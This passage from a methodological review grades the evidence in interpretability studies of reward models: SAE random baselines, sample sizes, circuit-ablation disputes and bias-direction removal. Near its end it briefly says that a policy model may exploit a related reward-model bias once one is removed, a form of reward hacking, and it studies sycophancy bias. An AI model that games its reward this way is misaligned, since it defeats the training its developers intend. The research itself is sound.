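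With three training runs per version, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so training evidently achieves something. But the gaps are small enough that a good score is weak evidence of real features unless it is compared with a partly random SAE's score on the same test. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than a verdict against SAEs.

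Their study covers language models, and none of the reward-model studies above reports these benchmarks. The problem with labels does carry over to reward models. GPT-4o's descriptions are the main evidence for what the features in *SAFER* and in Zhang and colleagues' model mean, and convincing descriptions are easy to obtain. One of Zhang and colleagues' features has the label "ethical considerations", but one of the three texts they print for it is a stock closing line inviting further questions.

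### Whether features recur between training runs

Random directions should fail at least one test, because they should not recur when someone retrains the SAE. Two sets of directions drawn independently in a space of many hundreds of dimensions will contain almost no close matches, so if a feature keeps recurring, something in the activations must be producing it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

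Removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. They did this because unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of them and in 11.3 percent of descriptions of stable features.

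Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. But each run divided that region differently, so a researcher could find the same information each time and name it differently.

Recurrence also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It matches features one to one, and a feature passes only if its encoder and decoder directions are both close to those of its match. The table shows the share of features that passed on Gemma-2-2B.

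| SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

By contrast, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE did. An SAE can therefore preserve predictions well long before its features stop changing. In one loosely matched pair of features, the description of the smaller SAE's feature was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the description of the reference SAE's feature was about mathematical expressions and code.

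These percentages may even be too high for runs with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position, out of thousands, in both lists. That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random weights.

The SAEs in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* were each trained on about 16 million tokens, near the low end of this range. They have a different design and come from different models, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But it would be risky to assume that a second training run would yield the same 200 features to suppress.

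Even if every training run found the same features, that would support only a presence claim, because all the runs learn from the same activations and can find the same patterns whether or not those patterns affect the score.

### Useful features that are not the model's own

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a feature can be useful without being one of the model's own units. On this view, many sets of features could be useful, and each should be judged by whether it helps someone find bad training data or correct a score.

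The recurrence results partly support this reply. If different SAEs divide the same region differently, a group of features may be dependable even when its individual features are not. Korznikov and colleagues reject this possibility because trained SAEs also had only a modest lead when the probe could use five features. But in five of their six comparisons, the lead was larger with five features than with one, which suggests that training improves groups of features more than single ones.

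A stronger argument is that researchers label, adjust and remove SAE features one at a time. If the features are meaningful only as a group, a label such as "ethical considerations" on a single feature can mislead an auditor, even if the whole set predicts scores well. An auditor who finds no feature for flattery also can't conclude that the reward model ignores flattery, since SAEs tend to miss rare features.

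The reply is strongest when someone has tested the use directly, as in the label-swapping experiment in *SAFER*. But a claim of usefulness also needs a comparison with practical alternatives. *SAFER* used GPT-4o to rate the features, but GPT-4o could instead have read the training pairs and picked those most relevant to safety. If that had worked as well, the SAE would have added little.

### What survives and what would settle the rest

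The random baseline problem affects claims about what a feature means, whether it is a natural unit of the model, and whether an SAE was needed to find it. It does not affect measured changes in a score, because if removing a feature lowers the score, that direction affects the score on the tested answers, whatever its label and however the researcher found it.

The 2024 finding about polite phrases still holds because it rests on edits to the text. The finding in *SAFER* that its ranking picks out training pairs with an unusually large influence on safety also holds. The evidence that the 32 features reveal how the reward model judges safety is much weaker, because *SAFER* never removed those features from the model and an SAE with random directions might have ranked the pairs almost as well.

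Zhang and colleagues' formula is exact by design, and their result with the random encoder supports the claim that pretraining the SAE improves accuracy. Their claim that the score breaks down into meaningful concepts depends mostly on labels. The detector in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is still accurate on familiar kinds of alteration, but the explanation that the SAE had separated stable and unstable features is open to doubt.

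A researcher could settle most of this by training several SAEs with different seeds on the same reward model, along with frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder versions, and using the same procedure to choose and label features from all of them. The chosen features should be compared with the best 32 from each frozen version, rather than with unselected random features, because selection alone can produce high scores. If the contrast scores of 16,384 features were independent, roughly normal noise, the highest would still be about four standard deviations above the average.

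The researcher would then remove each chosen set of features from the reward model and count how often the model's preference changed, both on new safety questions and on unrelated ones. Passing activations through each SAE without removing anything would show how much of the change came from imperfect reconstruction. If the trained features changed safety preferences more selectively than the random ones for every seed, the case for learned safety features would be much stronger. The researcher should also run the same test using the simple difference between average activations on safe and unsafe answers, because if that worked equally well, an SAE would be unnecessary for this purpose.

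## Precision and agreement across samples, analysts and models

A comparison with random features is weak evidence if it uses only a few answers. The GRADE term for this problem is imprecision, and the tests for five biases in Nadaf's library are an extreme example.

### Effect sizes from one to three pairs

Each test scores pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as length or a confident tone. The library subtracts the plain answer's score from the score of the answer with the trait, averages these differences, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is an effect size, Cohen's d. A positive value means the model scores answers with the trait higher on average.

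Dividing by the standard deviation makes d unreliable when there are very few pairs. With two pairs, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two differences. If the trait lowers one score by 1.0 and the other by 1.1, the average is −1.05, the standard deviation is 0.05 and d is −21. If it lowers them by 2 and 10, the average is −6, the standard deviation is 4 and d is −1.5. The second effect is nearly six times as large, but its d is much closer to zero because its two differences happen to lie further apart. With one pair, the standard deviation is zero and d is infinite, as it was for repetition.

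| Bias | Pairs | d (Skywork) | d (ArmoRM) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 | ±3.0 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | 2.40 | ±12.7 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | 0.91 | ±12.7 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 | ±12.7 |
| Repetition | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | None |

The margins, which Nadaf does not report, follow from Student's t distribution, the standard tool for averages of small samples. Every finite value is smaller than its margin, so each is compatible with no bias at all. (The infinite entries imply that the library divides by n when it computes the standard deviation. If it divided by n − 1 instead, only ArmoRM's sycophancy result would exclude zero.)

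Nadaf calls these results directional and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias, which would shrink the margin to about 0.4. A tool that looks for correlations between kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage, uses similarly small samples. Two points always lie on a straight line, so their correlation is almost always exactly 1 or −1. The tool gave Skywork a risk score of 1.00 and ArmoRM 0.60, and Nadaf places no weight on either number.

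### One preference pair, 64 components

Nadaf's main result, that attribution is a poor guide to patching, rests on six rank correlations. The strongest is −0.445, across Skywork's 64 components on one helpfulness pair. To find an approximate 95 percent interval for a correlation r, one first converts it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is −0.478 and the standard error is 1/√61, or 0.128. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.729 to −0.227, and converting back gives correlations of −0.62 to −0.22.

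The calculation treats the 64 components as a sample from a larger population, but they are all the attention and MLP components in Skywork. We want to know how much the correlation varies between preference pairs, and we can't estimate that from 64 values from a single pair. The apparently firm evidence of a negative relationship therefore doesn't extend to other inputs.

The other two Skywork pairs gave correlations of −0.255 and −0.067. If we treat the three correlations as the sample, their average is −0.256 and the interval runs from −0.73 to +0.21.

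Whether this estimate is too imprecise depends on the claim. If the claim is that components with large contributions tend to have small patching effects, the threshold is zero, and a rater should rate the evidence down because the interval crosses it. If the claim is only that attribution predicts patching effects poorly, a reasonable threshold might be a correlation of +0.5, and the whole interval lies below that. Nadaf makes the second claim and treats the individual correlations as rough estimates.

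The apparent strength of a relationship can also depend on the statistic used. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation was 0.125 and could easily be due to chance (P = 0.33). The ordinary correlation, which a few extreme components can dominate, was 0.42 (P = 0.0005).

### How large a sample, and of what

If those three Skywork correlations vary as much as correlations usually do, about 17 preference pairs would narrow the interval to 0.1 either side of the average. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair on one graphics processor, so the experiment would take a night. But three values give a poor estimate of the true spread, and if it is twice as large, the experiment would need nearly 60 pairs.

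A power analysis does this kind of calculation before the study begins. The researcher chooses the smallest effect worth detecting and works out how many observations would give a good chance, usually 80 percent, of detecting it. For the average difference within pairs, the number is roughly

n = (2.8 / d)².

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 requires about 32 pairs, and detecting one of 0.2 requires about 200. Nadaf's advice to use at least 30 pairs is therefore sound for medium-sized biases but not for small ones. Some interpretability researchers already choose sample sizes this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a power analysis in which detecting an effect of 0.67 required at least 86 units per model.

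*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) builds power analysis into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, preregisters the test and runs it on models that nobody has examined. The researcher then intervenes at a range of doses, with controls, and finally checks that the claim holds under new conditions without retuning. Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks. The prediction scored 0.97 on 300 new models, where 0.5 is chance. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed preregistered thresholds.

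Bugaud sets the sample size separately for each stage. This matters because a claim about one reward model needs many preference pairs, while a claim about reward models in general needs many models. If five randomly chosen models all show the same pattern, a researcher can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at least 55 percent of such models have it. Raising the 55 percent to 90 percent would take 29 models without an exception.

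For the intervention stage, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a formula that works for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of preference pairs in which an edit changes the winner. To estimate the average to within ε with an error probability of δ, a researcher needs at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

observations. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 738 preference pairs. If the researcher tests all 64 components and wants every interval to hold at once, δ must be divided by 64, and the number rises to 1,570. The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the results every hundred pairs and stops when they look good needs a wider interval, and Asiaee provides one that stays valid however often the researcher looks.

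According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a small pilot can predict how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, so researchers could register that amount beforehand, as clinical trials do. Some claims will remain undecided, because the undecided share shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of testing, so halving it takes four times as much testing.

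### The verdict on one circuit

A narrow interval applies to the result of only one procedure, and another analyst may reasonably choose a different one. Asiaee compressed a small image classifier and tested whether the compressed version still matched the original when values from one image replaced some of the values from another. The best-known setting of one compression method matched in 98.4 percent of tests when 10 percent of the values were swapped, but in only 55.9 percent when half were. More tests would make both figures more precise but would not close the gap between them.

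The best-studied dispute of this kind concerns a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "After Anna and Tom finished lunch, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that do this in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output.

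The researchers tested the circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages from similar prompts containing three different names, then measuring how strongly the model still preferred the right name to the wrong one. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the full model's preference. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the circuit against a list of validity criteria, notes that this figure has no confidence interval, so the margin of error could be 2 points or 15.

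Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the choice of ablation was likely to matter more than any such margin. They varied whether to replace a component's whole output or only individual connections between components, whether to use average activations or those from a single other prompt, and whether to do so at every token or only at those outside the circuit's description. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed gave a median score well above 100 percent.

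Even the order of the arithmetic changed the scores. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit alone gives gaps of 3 and 2. Adding up the points first gives 5 out of 5, or 100 percent. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave lower scores than the second.

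An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which the circuit differed most from the full model, and found bad mismatches on ordinary sentences from the original task.

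In a more recent study of the same task, Asiaee used an interval that narrows when scores vary little, and 102 prompts were enough to show that 13 heads recover at least 90 percent of the model's preference on average. But Asiaee counts any score above 100 percent as 100 and any score below zero as 0, which removes the extreme values that Miller and colleagues found. The result is precise only for scores capped this way and for the type of patching Asiaee used.

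Miller and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing an activation with zeros removes all the information it carried, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts keeps that information and removes only what differs between the prompts. A circuit therefore has to do less to pass a test that uses averages than one that uses zeros.

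They checked this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the right answer was known. In one of them, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changed nothing, but replacing it with zeros destroyed the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the second ablation. In earlier work, three automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of the true circuits, but they recovered them perfectly once the true circuits were defined using the same ablation as the methods.

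Analysts who disagree about a circuit may both be right if they used different ablations, because they were answering slightly different questions. In GRADE's terms, this is explained inconsistency, and a rater can handle it by naming the ablation in the claim.

### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how far analysts could disagree on the same task if they all made defensible choices. The work was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful as documentation only if a second analyst would report something compatible.

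Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit, the type of ablation, the metric and the rule for how many connections to keep, using only options from published software. Mahale registered the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the registered standard. A fixed program turned each of the circuits from the other 7,561 into a short statement of which part of the model dominates (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is.

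The most common statement, that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers, accounted for 41.1 percent of the results. The second most common, that it is small and mainly in the late layers, accounted for 28.5 percent. The chance that two randomly chosen combinations agree is the sum of the squared shares of all nine statements that occurred. The two most common contribute 0.169 and 0.081, and the other seven add about 0.018. The total is 0.268, so 73.2 percent of pairs disagree.

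The choice of prompts contributed almost nothing to this disagreement. When Mahale compared only combinations that used the same random sample of prompts, 73.1 percent of pairs still disagreed. A researcher who ran one analysis and computed a confidence interval over prompts would miss nearly all of the disagreement.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
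| Metric | 59.4% |
| Nothing, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Circuit size explains much of the contradiction between early and late layers. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all produced the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also produced only one statement, because they touch every component in the model. The statement produced for a very large circuit may therefore depend more on the rule for writing statements than on GPT-2.

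About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size got the right answer about half the time, so a careful analyst would probably have rejected them. Also, 52 percent of the circuits came from just one of the four metrics. For these reasons, careful analysts would probably disagree less than 73.2 percent of the time.

The disagreement among circuits of equal size is harder to dismiss. In 27.1 percent of pairs, the two circuits put the behaviour in different parts of the model. The median pair shared 4 percent of their connections, and two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance would predict, so they were not simply different descriptions of one mechanism. But the circuits were not arbitrary, because random circuits of matching size disagreed more often, in 38.2 percent of pairs.

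A rater could treat the disagreement that size accounts for as explained. The rest is unexplained inconsistency and should lower the grade of a claim about where GPT-2 small performs this task by at least one level.

### From GPT-2 small to graders

Mahale studied one model and one task, and had registered but not yet run a repeat on Pythia-160m, another small language model. Nobody knows whether analysts would disagree more or less about an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small.

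Some of these choices would matter less for reward models. The metric made the biggest difference in Mahale's study, and two of the four metrics compare the model's scores for possible next words. A reward model returns one number, so researchers have fewer ways to measure a change in its output. Many claims about reward models also concern a single direction at the last layer, which gives researchers far fewer options than they have when choosing among 32,491 connections. LLM judges produce words, so the choice of metric remains as much of a problem for them.

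An analyst who ablates part of a reward model has to choose what to replace its activations with, and that choice affects what the test measures. Suppose a component's activations indicate that the text is an answer rather than a question. Replacing them with zeros would remove that information, while replacing them with their average over many answers would keep it. The component might therefore look essential to length bias in the first analysis and irrelevant in the second.

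The GPT-2 results are therefore indirect evidence about graders. They are a good reason to test whether a claim about a mechanism holds under a different method, but not to lower the grade of every claim about a reward model. A single research team can run this test by repeating its analysis with two or three kinds of ablation. Nadaf's library, for example, offers three patching modes, but the published comparison with attribution used only one.

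### Disagreement with a known cause

The same analysis can also produce different results on different models. Under GRADE, disagreement lowers the rating only if nobody can explain it. One of the best explanations so far concerns the values that reward models favour.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, each built on a language model from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Psychologists had already sorted 263 of the words into agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

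Across 27 positively framed versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 negatively framed versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (d between 0.40 and 0.43). Both families ranked communion words highly, but the Llama-based models' ten highest-ranked tokens included an average of 2.33 agency words, compared with none for the Gemma-based models.

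The comparison is not an independent test, because the idea that the base model matters came from an earlier study of the same ten reward models. Developers also differ in their training data and methods, which could produce a difference between the families. Christian and colleagues dealt with both problems by looking for the pattern in the base models and then training their own reward models.

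In the base models, they first compared how probable each word was as an answer. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same split as the reward models, both before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They then combined the two probabilities into one score:

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The logarithms compare the two models, and the first factor gives little weight to words that neither would use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5. The score is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger difference in logarithms, 6.9, but its score is almost zero. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love".

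They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on the same preferences with the same settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. A second dataset gave similar results. The Llama and Gemma versions were close only after training on about 100,000 preferences, and even then a gap remained between each of them and a third version built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

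Christian and colleagues chose the base model and kept the training the same, so their result comes from an intervention and is not just a correlation. It does not show which feature of the base model matters, because the two base models differ in size, design and training text. The paper also doesn't report how much two reward models differ when only the random seed changes. That could matter for claims about internals, because *The price of knowing how a network computes* finds that training runs of the same recipe can give different answers to the same question about mechanism. But the gap appeared with two datasets and several amounts of data, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

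Evidence on whether reward models in general favour agency over communion is inconsistent. A better claim is that Llama-based reward models favour agency more than Gemma-based ones do, and a rater has no reason to lower its grade for inconsistency. This claim is still only about scores, because Christian and colleagues leave open how the preference passes from the base model into the reward model's internals.

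Researchers who find that length bias changes sign between reward models could test a suspected cause by training new models that differ only in that respect. They should first check that the original models really disagree. Nadaf highlights that Skywork penalises confidence and formatting while ArmoRM rewards both, but with two pairs per test, the intervals for the two models overlap almost completely.

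Agreement between reward models is also weaker evidence when they share a base model. Skywork and ArmoRM are both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, so a pattern they share may come from Llama. Nadaf reports that the gap between preferred and rejected answers builds up through the layers similarly in both, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. However, each figure comes from one preference pair, and any two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end will correlate strongly. Finding the same pattern in a Gemma-based reward model would be stronger evidence than finding it in a third Llama-based one.

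## Directness: from the tested model to the one in use

A study with plenty of data on two open reward models can still leave a developer unsure about the reward model in their own pipeline. GRADE's name for this problem is indirectness, and it can arise from four gaps between a study and a claim. The developer may use a different model, or may need it to score different kinds of text. The researcher's edit may change the score through a mechanism that ordinary answers never activate. The study may also measure scores when the developer cares about how a language model behaves after training on them. The score is then a surrogate, like the calcium levels measured in place of fractures in the kidney trials.

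### Which findings carry over to other models

Claims about the closed reward models behind commercial chatbots rely on generalizing from open ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify this and lists five ways a component of one model may correspond to a component of another. The table applies each to a length direction in a reward model.

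| Type of match | What the two components share | Example for a length direction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same job | Removing it changes how each model scores long answers |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | It starts to affect the score after a similar number of preference pairs |
| Positional | Their depth in the network | It becomes readable about halfway through both models |
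| Relational | Their links to other components | It overlaps with the reward direction with the same sign |
| Configurational | Their region of weight or activation space | It points the same way in both models |

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look at the preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four small Pythia language models (14 to 410 million parameters). The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The heads' positions in the network varied more, so a claim about when they appear would carry over better than a claim about where they are.

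This was an easy case, because all the models learned from the same text and attending to the preceding token helps any language model. A reward model's preference for long or short answers depends on the preference data, which each company chooses for itself. Reward models also inherit some preferences from their base models.

### Removing a direction from five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran the same experiments on five reward models. Three come from the Skywork-V2 series and share a training procedure but have different base models: Llama with 8 billion parameters, Qwen with 8 billion, and Qwen with 0.6 billion. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model.

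Each direction is the difference between the average final activations of answers with a trait and answers without it, scaled to length 1:

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / ‖mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻‖.

To remove it, they use the projection from the earlier length example, with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 removes the whole component along p. To remove several directions, they first adjust them to be at right angles to one another and then subtract each in turn.

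Suppose activations have two dimensions, with an average of (5, 1) for long answers and (2, 5) for short ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its norm, 5, gives p = (0.6, −0.8). If the reward direction is w = (1, 2), then w·p = −1, so this model penalises length. A short wrong answer with h = (1, 3) scores 7, higher than a wordy correct answer with h = (4, 1), which scores 6.

For the wordy answer, p·h = 1.6, and removing p gives h′ = (3.04, 2.28) and a score of 7.6. For the short answer, p·h = −1.8, and removing p gives h′ = (2.08, 1.56) and a score of 5.2. The wordy answer, which is correct, now scores higher. With α = 0.5 it would still score higher, by 6.8 to 6.1.

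### Length, uncertainty and position

In their length test, Fein and colleagues compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with short and wordy correct ones. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the short correct answers 171 and the wordy correct answers 477. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

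| Reward model | Short correct answer (%) | Wordy correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, and its 83.7 percent score came from choosing the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Removing the direction closed most of that gap in three of them. The change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

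In Trott's terms, the functional match holds fairly well but the relational match fails. All five models have a direction that separates long from short answers, but it overlaps positively with the reward direction in DeBERTa and negatively in the newer models. A developer who assumed that a newer model shared DeBERTa's bias would correct it the wrong way. Even with the same training procedure, the drop from wordiness was 13.9 percentage points for the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 7.5 for the Llama-based one.

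To study uncertainty, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Hedging a correct answer this way made the models prefer it to a wrong one less often, by 22.6 points on average. After removal, the penalty was within 4 points of zero in every model.

The edit also left the models some ability to tell when hedging was appropriate. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the unedited Skywork-Llama-8B almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one. After the edit, it preferred the direct version on 65.4 percent of the questions it had ranked correctly and 33.7 percent of those it had ranked incorrectly.

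The best strength for an edit varied between models. In a related test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured whether the models preferred high confidence on correct answers. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confidence had apparently carried useful information.

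Removal reduced position bias in DeBERTa but not in Skywork-Llama-8B. The researchers moved the correct option between A, B, C and D in mathematics questions and measured how much each model's accuracy varied. DeBERTa's standard deviation fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after removal, while Skywork-Llama-8B's was 7.6 before and 7.7 after. This bias also reversed between older and newer models, with DeBERTa favouring the last option and the newer models favouring the first.

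### Sycophancy and model style

Removing one direction did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers a model ranked correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer 24 percent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63 percent (DeBERTa) of the time.

On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, removing an agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. The edit also made the model less likely to accept correct suggestions on questions it had originally got wrong, with the rate falling from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On mathematics questions, the edit made both results worse in the AllenAI model, which accepted wrong suggestions more often (88.7 percent, up from 75.6) and correct ones less often (27.6 percent, down from 96.3).

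To study model style, the researchers measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated that with the response's reward. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average absolute correlation was only about 0.1. These correlations don't show that the reward models favor the style itself, since text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better.

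Fein and colleagues class style, like sycophancy, as resistant to removal. Their evidence on style is weaker because it comes from classifiers, not from editing the scores. They trained a classifier to detect a trait in the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length in the AllenAI model, the classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. For style, it fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. That looks much like the result for position, which they class as removable. Removing a style direction and measuring the rewards would be a more direct test.

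### From mathematics problems to other text

A direction found in mathematics answers may have a different effect on ordinary conversation. Fein and colleagues first checked that their edits did not damage the models' judgment on RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. Average accuracy fell from 70.1 percent to 69.3 percent after the edit that removed length. The largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points, in the AllenAI model. The researchers had decided to accept a loss of up to 5 points, which is lenient because only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

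They also tested whether the uncertainty edit worked as intended on this benchmark. The edit reversed 257 preferences. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the originally preferred ones 2.40, so the direction responds to hedging in unfamiliar text.

The length results are harder to interpret. Removing the direction nearly eliminated DeBERTa's correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2. The newer models already gave longer answers higher scores on this benchmark, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, and the edit raised these slightly. Fein and colleagues see this as the expected effect of removing a penalty on length. But longer answers in the benchmark may also be better, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the edit made the scores fairer.

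For a later test on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, they fitted a new length direction to answers from that set instead of reusing the mathematics one. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the new direction lowered the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same request from 0.065 to 0.032, whereas removing the mathematics direction had helped wordy answers. The two directions therefore seem to push the score in opposite ways within one model. Anyone claiming that length bias lies along one direction should state which kind of text the direction came from.

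### Artificial edits and ordinary scoring

At the last layer, setting the length component to zero produces the same preferences as setting it to its average. Switching between the two values shifts every score by the same amount, and preferences depend only on the gaps between scores. So although zero may seem artificial, because every real answer has a length, using it doesn't weaken the evidence that the direction affects which answer wins.

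Shinoda and colleagues edited neurons throughout the network, most of them in early layers. They replaced each neuron's activation with its median, for about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX and 21,500 in the 2-billion-parameter reward model GRM. Each median is ordinary by itself, but probably no real answer produces all of them at once. Later layers then process this unusual combination, so a change in score is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses these neurons.

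### From scores to chosen answers

When a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the reward model directly determines which answer the user sees. Fein and colleagues tested their length edit this way. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval requests, and a judge compared the edited reward model's choice with the unedited model's, adjusting for length. The edited version won 54.4 percent of comparisons for DeBERTa, between 51.5 and 51.8 percent for the three Skywork models, and 46.2 percent for the AllenAI model.

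The edit improved AllenAI's scores on wordy mathematics answers more than those of the other three newer models, but AllenAI was the only one of the four whose choices got worse. A large improvement in scores on one kind of text therefore did not guarantee better choices on another.

In the same test on 807 mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

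*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the study by Fein and colleagues, reports the same results, so a rater should count them once. It uses them to compare the edit with an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all AlpacaEval answers, that method cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same request, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The overall correlation includes answers to different requests, such as essays and one-line replies, but a reward model choosing an answer compares only answers to the same request. On mathematics questions, Huang and colleagues' method lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

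### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

In reinforcement learning, the language model can also learn to write answers unlike any that researchers used to test the edit. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, removing one bias from a reward model may lead the language model to exploit a related one. The argument begins with what this training aims for. Developers usually reward high scores and penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. The ideal result is

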